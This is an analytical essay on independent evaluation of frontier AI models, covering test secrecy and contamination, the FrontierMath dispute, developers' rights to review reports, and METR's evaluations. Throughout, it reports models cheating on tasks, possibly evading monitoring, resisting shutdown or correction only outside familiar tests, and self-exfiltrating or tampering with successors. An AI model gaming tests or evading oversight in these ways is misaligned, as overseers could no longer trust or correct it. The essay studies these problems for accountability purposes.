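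Some of these questions can't be answered in the short time before a launch. Writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that future models might misbehave less often because they had learned to evade the developer's monitoring. It said that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could not rule this out, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems. An evaluator could investigate this over several months without delaying a release, and the developer would have less reason to rush the work.

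Legislators have begun to adopt this approach. Kalkar and colleagues report that an Illinois law will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, while a bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months.

With a fixed schedule, a dangerous model may appear between assessments. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol within 11 months, so a yearly audit could have missed all four launches. Periodic assessment should therefore supplement launch testing for substantially more capable models, but could replace it for minor updates. A sharp rise in ability during training could also trigger an extra assessment.

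Developers can prepare for a known date too, perhaps by improving their monitoring for a few weeks or postponing a risky project. An evaluator can make this harder by examining logs from the whole period since its last visit and choosing some of the dates itself.

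## Keeping the tests from the developer

Evaluators try to keep their test questions from developers because a model can learn to pass a test without having the property the test measures. For example, an evaluator can test whether a model accepts correction by telling it to stop halfway through a task. If the developer trains the model on examples of this test, the model may learn to stop only when the task and message resemble those examples. It could then score perfectly and still resist when a customer words the instruction differently.

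Recent models can easily tell which answers count as safe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice questions about misaligned behaviour with two system prompts. The model chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. The researchers took this as a sign that their questions were clear. It also makes a good score weak evidence of alignment, since a model with bad aims could pick out the safe answer too, though it doesn't suggest that GPT-5.2 is secretly misaligned.

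Training can also stop a model from misbehaving on a test without stopping it elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure computer code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. They then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on the standard test, so a developer that relied on that test would have thought the repair had worked. But when the researchers added a coding instruction like those in the original training data, the model again gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions, though only some of the time.

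A few hundred examples can be enough to spoil a test. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a medical safety test with 30% of its cases public and 70% private. The researchers built two systems to exploit the public cases. One received those cases and their answers along with each question, and the other was a small model fine-tuned on 330 examples. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

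Developers can contaminate a test by accident, because they train models on huge collections of text that nobody reads in full. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined. A developer can also misuse a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and releasing the one with the best score, which will usually be partly due to luck. The paper mentions a leading developer that tried 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and then published the top scorer.

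### Prompts on the developer's servers

Evaluators want to keep their test questions from the developer, but they usually test a closed model through the developer's API, which receives the questions as plain text. Even a test written in complete secrecy therefore stops being secret the first time the evaluator uses it.

The usual protection is zero data retention, in which the developer agrees not to store the prompts and outputs that pass through its servers. OpenAI says it has given this to outside assessors "where needed", but doesn't say who decides when it is needed. A report that mentions zero data retention should also state whether it covered every run, including early ones made while the evaluator was still fixing its software.

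The evaluator can't inspect the servers, so it has to trust the developer to keep its word and configure its systems correctly. The developer seems fairly unlikely to harvest test questions deliberately, because an employee could expose it and the company would look terrible. A mistake is more plausible, and Trask and colleagues warn that private test data could slip into later training even with a contract and a no-logging system in place.

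Developers also have a legitimate reason to keep logs. If a tester misused a helpful-only model, or an agent escaped from its test environment, the prompts and outputs would help the developer work out what had happened. As a reasonable compromise, the evaluator could keep the full logs and hand over the relevant part after an incident.

### Running the test somewhere else

An evaluator that has a model's weights can run the test on its own machines, so the developer never sees the questions. METR could do this with DeepSeek's models. Developers of closed models don't allow it. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

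One proposed alternative is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The developer or the evaluator rents a machine with such a chip. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running on it, which both parties check against the software they have agreed to trust. The developer then sends the model and the evaluator sends the test, both over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall scores and shuts down.

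Each party may also want to hide some of its own code, but hidden code could copy the other party's secrets and send them out. Trask and colleagues therefore let hidden code use only functions from an approved list, none of which can communicate with the outside. Neither party's code runs until both have approved it.

In the first trial with a commercial model, they tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that belongs to the industry consortium MLCommons. In another trial, with Singapore's AI safety institute, they used a private set of prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. An earlier 2024 trial with the British institute and Anthropic used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset.

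An enclave requires much less trust than zero data retention does. The parties must still trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is secret, and a flaw in any other layer of software could expose the test. The design also depends on the manufacturer and the cloud provider not working together to break it. In the Gemini trial, Google owned both the cloud and the model, and many of the paper's authors work at Google. A cloud company with no stake in the model would be a more convincing host.

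Enclaves also suit some tests better than others. The published design releases only overall scores, which is fine for a list of short questions. An evaluator that has to read long transcripts to see whether an agent cheated would need a different arrangement. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but Charnock and colleagues thought in January 2026 that such tools still had to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone could rely on them at scale.

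### Contracts, shared results and published tasks

If a developer commissions a test, the contract may give it ownership of the questions and answers, which would entitle it to see them. OpenAI's published contract extracts treat the work an assessor produces for the company as OpenAI's confidential information. An evaluator can protect itself by writing the test beforehand, keeping ownership, and getting a written promise that the developer won't train on the test or use it to choose between versions of a model. The evaluator would struggle to detect a breach, but a whistleblower could at least cite the promise, and a court could enforce it.

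Evaluators also reveal their tests when they report results. A transcript of a model resisting shutdown contains the task, the order to stop and usually enough detail for the developer to rebuild the test. Scores reveal less, but a developer that can ask for a new score every week can keep adjusting the model until it improves. Evaluators can limit how often they score new versions, share transcripts from only some of the tasks, and stop counting any task they have shared. They still have to trust that the developer hasn't worked out the remaining tasks from the ones it saw.

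Once a test is published, its questions and answers may end up in training data, and a model with web access can look them up during the test. *Glasseek* (2026), a study of AI agents that do research on the web, documents five forms of this problem, including agents finding the reference answers directly and agents finding records of earlier agents' solutions. The study recommends blocking known websites and restricting which files an agent can open. Such blocks can miss a new copy of the test on an unfamiliar site, and they don't address answers the model learned in training.

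Fresh variants help with both problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends tests that add new questions every month or generate them when the test is run, along with hidden question sets under strict access controls. For the correction test, an evaluator could change the task, the wording of the order, the method of shutdown and how close the model is to finishing. A model that accepts correction only in the published version should score lower on the variants. But a developer that knows how the variants are made can produce its own and train on them. Readers also have to trust the evaluator's judgement that the new versions are as difficult as the old.

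It would help if evaluation reports listed which of these routes were open. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a card that does something similar for public rankings of AI agents. The card marks exposure during training, lookup during the test, and leaks through the surrounding software each as open, partial, closed or unknown. The proposal does not treat an open route as proof that anything passed through it. That distinction matters in the best-known dispute over a developer's access to a test.

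### FrontierMath

In one unusually well-documented case, a developer paid for a test that most people thought it couldn't see. The test, Epoch AI's FrontierMath, is a set of several hundred mathematics problems, not a safety test.

Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed NDAs, and Epoch AI had told them not to send problems by email or type them into online editors, in case they leaked. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a new model that had solved slightly over 25% of the problems. According to Fortune (2025), earlier leading models had managed less than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Earlier versions hadn't mentioned the company.

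In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI published a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the online forum LessWrong, objecting mainly that contributors hadn't known who was paying or who might see their work. Some might have refused to take part if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in reply. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Several readers asked him to get the promise in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that even a written promise would help, since nobody could check whether OpenAI had kept it.

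Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. Epoch AI had asked to disclose OpenAI's role before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but it told only some of them.

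Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the hidden set for independent checks was still in development, although Besiroglu's reply made it sound as if it already existed. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own test. When OpenAI announced the score, it had most of the answers, and nobody outside the company had a hidden set to check the score with.

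This shows that OpenAI had access to the problems and that disclosure came late. It doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems or used them to guide development. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, denied that the company had used them to guide the development of o1 or o3.

Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that the released o3 scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test in April 2025. There are innocent explanations for the suspicious-looking difference from 25%, because a developer can let a model think for longer or give it better tools. Cheating doesn't explain the difference very well, since a model that had memorised the answers should also have done well when Epoch AI tested it.

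Later models provide better evidence because Epoch AI could compare their scores on the problems OpenAI had with their scores on the ones it didn't. When it tested GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, the hardest group, the model solved eight problems at least once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight were among the 20 that OpenAI had never received. In 2026 Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gave separate scores for a newer model, GPT-5.4 Pro:

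| Problems | What Epoch AI kept from OpenAI | Score on the rest | Score on the held-out part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | Solutions to 53 problems | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 (48 problems) | 20 problems and their solutions | 25% | 55% |

The two differences point in opposite directions, and Epoch AI found neither statistically significant. The Tier 4 check is in principle the stronger of the two, because OpenAI has the wording of all 290 easier problems and could pay mathematicians to solve the 53 whose solutions it lacks. But even the Tier 4 problems weren't completely hidden, because Epoch AI had typed them into the ordinary ChatGPT website to test GPT-5 Pro. This sent the problems through OpenAI's servers, but not Epoch AI's solutions.

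Later in 2026 The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Tier 4, although OpenAI was the only developer with access to the problems. Memorised answers seem unlikely to account for much of OpenAI's recent scores. This evidence doesn't settle what happened with o3 in 2024. A developer with access could still have gained from using the problems to measure its progress during development, which competitors couldn't do.

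Epoch AI now states OpenAI's funding and access next to its results, and it has built newer benchmarks on different terms. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, launched in July 2026, consists of problems that no mathematician had solved, so there were no solutions to leak. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI is the benchmark's sole owner, and anyone may buy the programs that check proposed answers. At launch OpenAI was the only buyer. Equal terms are better than secret exclusive access, but a developer could still use the checking programs to train a model by trial and error.

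Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) goes further and publishes everything, including all 68 problems and the code that runs the test. No solutions were known in August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then can't have learned one. As solutions appear, Epoch AI can drop any problem that was solved before a newer model's training data ends, and compare all models on the rest. This works because the answers are hard to find and a computer can check them. It wouldn't work for a test of whether a model accepts correction, because the safe answer is obvious and it is hard to know whether the model would give it outside the test.

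### An illustration of a held-out check

The FrontierMath results show that a hidden set can be too small to settle the question. Suppose a developer has seen 300 tasks and the evaluator has hidden another 50. If the model passes 90 of the 300 (30%) and 10 of the 50 (20%), the gap is ten percentage points.

If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 300 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.062, or 6.2 points.

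The 95% range for the true gap runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the result is inconclusive. The model may have gained nothing from the developer's access, or it may have gained a great deal.

Suppose instead that the evaluator had hidden 300 tasks and the model had passed 60 of them, again 20%. The standard error falls to about 3.5 points and the range narrows to about 3 to 17, so chance is no longer a good explanation. All of the improvement comes from the larger hidden set. With only 50 hidden tasks, the standard error would not fall below 5.7 points no matter how many visible tasks the evaluator added. An evaluator that hides only a token number of tasks can say it has a held-out test, but that test may be too small to detect a problem.

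The two sets must also be equally hard, or the gap may only reflect harder hidden tasks. The simplest way to arrange this is to write all the tasks first and choose the hidden ones at random before the developer sees any. If it is too late for that, the evaluator can test models from other developers that have seen neither set. If those models also score ten points lower on the hidden tasks, difficulty probably explains the gap.

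A clear gap between the two sets of scores wouldn't show that the developer cheated, since leaked tasks can get into training data by accident. Equal scores wouldn't completely clear the model either, because training it on many similar tasks could raise its scores on both sets. On a mathematics test, higher scores might just mean that the model had become better at mathematics, but on the correction test they could mean that it had learned to recognise tests of that kind and behave well in them.

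### The case against secrecy

Developers need details to repair faults. If an evaluator reports only that a model resisted shutdown in 7% of runs, the developer can't tell whether the model misunderstood the order, put too much weight on finishing its task, or tried to preserve itself. Each would need a different repair. Without examples, the developer might also dismiss the result, perhaps correctly, as a mistake in the test.

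The evaluator can give the developer full transcripts for a random part of the test and keep the rest hidden. After the developer has changed the model, the evaluator runs the hidden part. If the model has improved on the tasks the developer saw but not on the others, the repair was too narrow. The evaluator then has to write new tasks to replace the ones it gave away. This is expensive, and a small organisation may not be able to do it for every release.

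Outsiders also need details to check the evaluator, as the errors in FrontierMath show. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Companies and journalists had been comparing models on a test with many faulty questions for more than a year.

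Secrecy must have made the errors harder to find, though it wasn't the only cause, since expert mathematicians had vetted the problems and still missed them. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems, so thousands of mathematicians who might have spotted a mistake never saw the others. Evaluators could reduce this risk by letting a competing evaluator or a government institute read the hidden tasks under an NDA, and by publishing tasks once they stop using them.

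Private test-makers may also have their own biases and interests. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) point to Scale AI, which ranks models with private tests and has listed as customers two developers whose models it ranks, OpenAI and Cohere. A company that sells training data has an incentive to design tests that its clients' models do well on. Even if its staff are honest, a model might do better because the same people wrote its training examples and judged its answers.

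Bansal and Maini tried to measure this second effect with a simulation in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the expert staff of two data companies. Each model wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. Both copies then answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged the results. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 51% of the time, rating the two about equal. Claude preferred that copy only 39% of the time, clearly favoring the one trained on Claude's answers.

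The simulation may exaggerate the effect because it used language models rather than human experts, and language models are known to favour their own writing. Bansal and Maini also say they don't see this bias in Scale AI's current rankings. Their evidence supports disclosure more than distrust of any particular company. They recommend that test-makers publish their financial ties to developers and that the people who supply training data be separate from those who evaluate models.

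This bias matters less when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, than when someone has to judge whether a reply was deceptive or a model accepted correction willingly. Evaluators who keep such tests secret could still publish their scoring rules, a few sample tasks and how often two independent judges agreed. A developer could learn something from the scoring rules, but would have much less to train on than if it had the full test.

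## Clearing the report for publication

An evaluator usually sends a draft of its findings to the developer before anyone else reads them. The developer may check the draft for mistakes, remove its own confidential information, or decide whether the evaluator can publish the report. People tend to call all three "review", but some threaten the evaluator's independence much more than others.

Suppose an evaluator gets past a model's safeguards in 40 attempts and concludes that the safeguards are weak. In a check for accuracy, the developer might point out that someone had left a filter off during five of the attempts, and the evaluator could investigate and decide for itself. With a right of redaction, the developer could remove the wording of the attacks, but readers would still learn that the safeguards were weak. With a right to block conclusions, the developer could stop the evaluator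 from publishing that finding.

Developers have good reasons to read drafts. Anthropic says some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. METR also thinks it reasonable for a developer to make sure an evaluator doesn't accidentally leak the developer's secrets. But these reasons don't justify blocking a conclusion that reveals no secrets.

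### What OpenAI's contracts allow

Most contracts between developers and evaluators are confidential, but in November 2025 OpenAI published extracts from some of its own. The extracts seem to come from more than one agreement, since the outside party is a "Supplier" in one and a "Researcher" in another. A particular evaluator may therefore not have agreed to all the terms.

The definition of confidential information covers anything about OpenAI's business, technology or research that the evaluator learns while doing the work. It also covers the evaluator's own work product, which presumably means its scores, notes and draft report, so a finding becomes confidential as soon as the evaluator makes it. The definition excludes information that is already public and information that the evaluator already had or properly received from someone else.

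The evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and publication, as long as it reveals no confidential information without advance permission. OpenAI must also approve the text in writing before "any publication or disclosure". On a plain reading, this covers a private warning to a government institute as well as a public report. Another extract permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, but this doesn't cover voluntary warnings. An evaluator that wanted to give one would have to ask OpenAI or rely on whatever protection whistleblower law offers.

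Releasing the model only partly loosens these terms. A "Non-Public Model" is defined to include any version or snapshot that the public doesn't have on the proposed publication date. This excludes the released version but still covers early checkpoints and helpful-only models, which OpenAI doesn't normally release. Evaluators depend on helpful-only models to measure dangerous abilities, so OpenAI keeps control over some of the most important results after launch. The supplier's terms also require written approval whether or not the model is public. The researcher's terms allow non-commercial publication of results from the public version without approval.

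Under the terms in one extract, most duties of confidentiality end two years after the disclosure, except for those covering trade secrets. An evaluator could therefore reveal in June 2028 what it learned in June 2026. By then the finding would probably concern a model that hardly anyone used, because OpenAI replaces its models every few months.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit the review to those grounds or set a deadline for an answer. A safer clause would let the developer object only to listed kinds of secret, treat silence after ten working days as consent, and send disputes to an outside expert under the same NDA. The evaluator would then know from the start that it could publish conclusions the developer didn't like.

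OpenAI names three reports that were published after it reviewed them: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5. These are evidence that OpenAI does approve publications, but the public can't compare the published versions with the drafts.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

METR was unusually open about OpenAI's review when it published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It had worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post.

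OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint, to a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), and to the model's raw chain of thought. It also supplied a guide to setting up the model with Codex, its coding tool, and updated its answers to some questions METR had asked earlier in the year about the company's internal use of AI.

METR detected more cheating than it had from any public model tested with the same basic software. As a result, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted those attempts:

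| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. The highest figure is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR added that the instructions it gives a model can affect how often the model cheats, so the cheating rate didn't depend only on GPT-5.6 Sol.

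METR had no robust measurement of its own, so it relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected misbehaviour by the model and disclosed it to METR.

METR and OpenAI informally agreed that OpenAI would check METR's post for secrets but would not judge its conclusions about safety. METR says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result of this review, and that it was free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But it also told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

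This right mattered more than usual because METR's own measurement had failed, and much of its remaining evidence about the model had come from OpenAI in confidence. If METR had concluded from the same evidence that the model was dangerous, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion.

I see little reason to doubt METR's account, but an informal understanding is most likely to break down when a finding threatens a launch.

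The role of OpenAI's communications team is also hard to explain if the review was a check for secrets, because lawyers and engineers are better placed to find them. But the team may only have coordinated the announcement.

### How METR cleared the Frontier Risk Report

A month earlier, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report* on better terms. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

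METR sent all four companies a draft one week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to ask for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The companies could therefore withhold facts but not veto METR's conclusions about the industry.

However, a company could withdraw for any reason until it had approved the use of its information, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. So a company could apparently read its private report, dislike it and drop out. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether another joined and withdrew.

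Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement, so some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction, partly because it needs good working relationships with the companies.

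The same concern influenced METR's decision to leave out some unflattering claims that were weak and of little relevance. A careful evaluator would drop many such claims anyway, so the omissions are troubling only if METR was less willing to drop equally weak flattering claims.

METR probably had to offer some of these concessions to get four competitors to take part in an untried exercise. Letting companies withdraw silently is the hardest concession to defend, because it hides the companies that readers would most want to ask about. Under a better rule, METR would name the participants at the start, and any of them could still leave, but only publicly. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the evaluator and the public.

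### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low. Anthropic redacts the public versions. METR can tell readers whether the redacted passages matter, but only if Anthropic lets it publish that assessment.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the report's full text with the redacted version. It considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small and justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers more about the evidence it had shared on differences between its models.

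METR also asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions, including that the company knew of no hidden ability METR's tests would miss. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers. METR got permission to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It had completed only one interview when it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

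Private corrections like this improve a developer's report but can hide how bad the first draft was. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones in Anthropic's report, while the published version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the original problems, although some of the issues in the published review were new. Readers saw a better report and a milder review, so they could easily have overestimated how well Anthropic assesses itself without outside help.

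In March 2026, METR (2026) found a good solution by publishing separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and explaining the differences. It did the same in May for a report on whether the model could automate research, and recommended reading the review of the original version.

In that original review, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about use of the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests.

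METR used its harshest wording in October 2026, in a fairly brief review of another Anthropic report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

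Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing. The reviewers made only minor edits in response to its comments and changed none of their conclusions. This is good evidence that a developer with a veto will sometimes allow damaging criticism to be published. A veto would have been awkward for Anthropic, which had publicly committed to stronger outside assessment a month earlier.

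In November, METR got better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

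An outsider who has read both versions of a report can also notice differences in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers a firmer upper limit than Anthropic had given METR.

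### What published reports can't reveal

Suppose an evaluator completes 20 evaluations and finds serious problems in five of them, but developers block four of those five reports. The public sees 16 reports, one of them critical. It would see the same record from an evaluator that completed 16 evaluations, found a serious problem in one and published everything. The first evaluator found serious problems in 25% of its evaluations and the second in about 6%, but readers can't tell this from the published reports.

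An evaluator may also censor itself by leaving out sentences it expects the developer to object to. It could then truthfully say that the developer had changed nothing in the draft.

A register of evaluations would make blocked reports easier to notice. Medical journals generally require researchers to register a clinical trial before it begins, partly so that people can tell when unwelcome results go unpublished. An AI evaluator could similarly record the developer, the model and the main questions before testing. An independent body could keep the entry private until the model's release, to protect the developer's plans. If no report appeared within six months, journalists and legislators would know which evaluation to ask about, though there might be an innocent explanation, such as a broken test.

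Registration wouldn't help when a published report leaves out evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for people to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, so two competent evaluators could read the same evidence and disagree. If the developer withholds the evidence, the public can't tell how close the decision was.

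Cotra is right that publication should be the default, though some evidence would help attackers or competitors. When that evidence is withheld, a second evaluator could read the full report under NDA and say publicly whether it agrees with the first. Readers can also look for a statement of who had to approve the report, what they could remove, and whether the conclusions depend on anything missing. METR now puts such a statement at the top of its reports. When an evaluator gives none, readers shouldn't assume that it was free to publish.

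### Whether dependence makes evaluators less candid

METR's admissions suggest that dependence has affected what it emphasises and which comparisons it makes, but its reviews of Anthropic contain plenty of criticism that a company would not want published. Both can be true because the reviews mostly criticise Anthropic's evidence and reasoning. In October 2025 and in May, October and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk itself was low.

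The risk may have been low, but METR has not yet tested whether it could publish the opposite verdict about a company that had a veto. The evidence suggests that dependence on developers softens the details of reports more than their conclusions, though most of that evidence comes from METR. Because METR takes no money from developers and discloses its terms in unusual detail, its record probably makes the field look more candid than it is.

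Some critics think METR is so close to the companies that no contract could fix the problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gives them. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. AI evaluation has too few experts to exclude everyone with a friend at a developer, but an evaluator could at least keep staff with close ties to a developer off that developer's assessment.

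A broader criticism is that evaluations mainly serve the companies. A developer gets skilled testing cheaply and can cite a respected evaluator in its system card, but it usually has no duty to act on the results. The public may then believe that someone is overseeing the company, and legislators may feel less pressure to require real oversight. The critics also object that evaluators look for evidence that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to prove that it is safe.

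The critics are right that there is no duty to act, and METR conceded much of their point about oversight in its warning about GPT-5.6 Sol. Their charge that evaluations are mainly publicity doesn't fit the October 2026 review well, since the phrase "far from adequate" would not help a company promote itself. A company could still quote METR's agreement that the risk was low and leave out the rest.

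Evaluators reply that they learn more from partial access than from none. METR called the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation an excellent step forward, and supports trying out the practical side of outside evaluation before anyone sets up formal oversight. METR's *Progress Report* says that the deeper access behind the *Frontier Risk Report* let METR put limits on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. The correction about Anthropic's training also supports the evaluators' argument, because it came from a good question asked by an outsider with confidential access.

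This reply is convincing about learning but less so about accountability. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an early post from the blog AI Lab Watch, noted that outside tests can improve a developer's own risk assessment, but they provide public accountability only if the evaluator can publish. An evaluator that signs away that right may still make a model safer, but the public has to take the developer's word for it. Evaluators should therefore accept redaction of real secrets and refuse contracts that let a developer block their conclusions. Anthropic's November terms suggest that at least one developer will agree to this.

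## Evaluators working inside the company

Since autumn 2026, some evaluators have worked inside the developers they assess. This gives them more to report, including information the developer may not want reported. According to Anthropic, embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases it, and talk directly to employees.

Apollo Research gives further reasons not to rely on tests of a finished model. During internal use, a misaligned model could tamper with its successor or run copies of itself outside the company's control. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model and how staff respond to an alarm.

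Embedding evaluators may also help when models can recognise tests. They can read records of a model's ordinary work for employees, where the model has fewer cues that it is being assessed.

### The September 2026 pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the essay's three steps. First, every leading developer would admit independent evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards that limit the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Evaluators come first because companies that agree to slow down need a way to check that their competitors are doing the same.

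In a passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei proposed "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team from an organisation such as METR. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and the finished model. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers. According to Nolan, the evaluators would have permanent access equal to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

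Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI too, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

"Employee-like" is a vague standard because employees see very different things. Sales staff usually can't open training records, and a researcher may know only one project well. Nolan's comparison with the risk-assessment teams is more useful, since an evaluator can find out what those teams see and object if it is shown less.

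Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In Anthropic's summary, signatories pledged "to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording doesn't mention employee-like access or the right to publish, so a developer could satisfy it with a short outside test of a finished model and still break the 12 September pledge.

### Anthropic's evaluators

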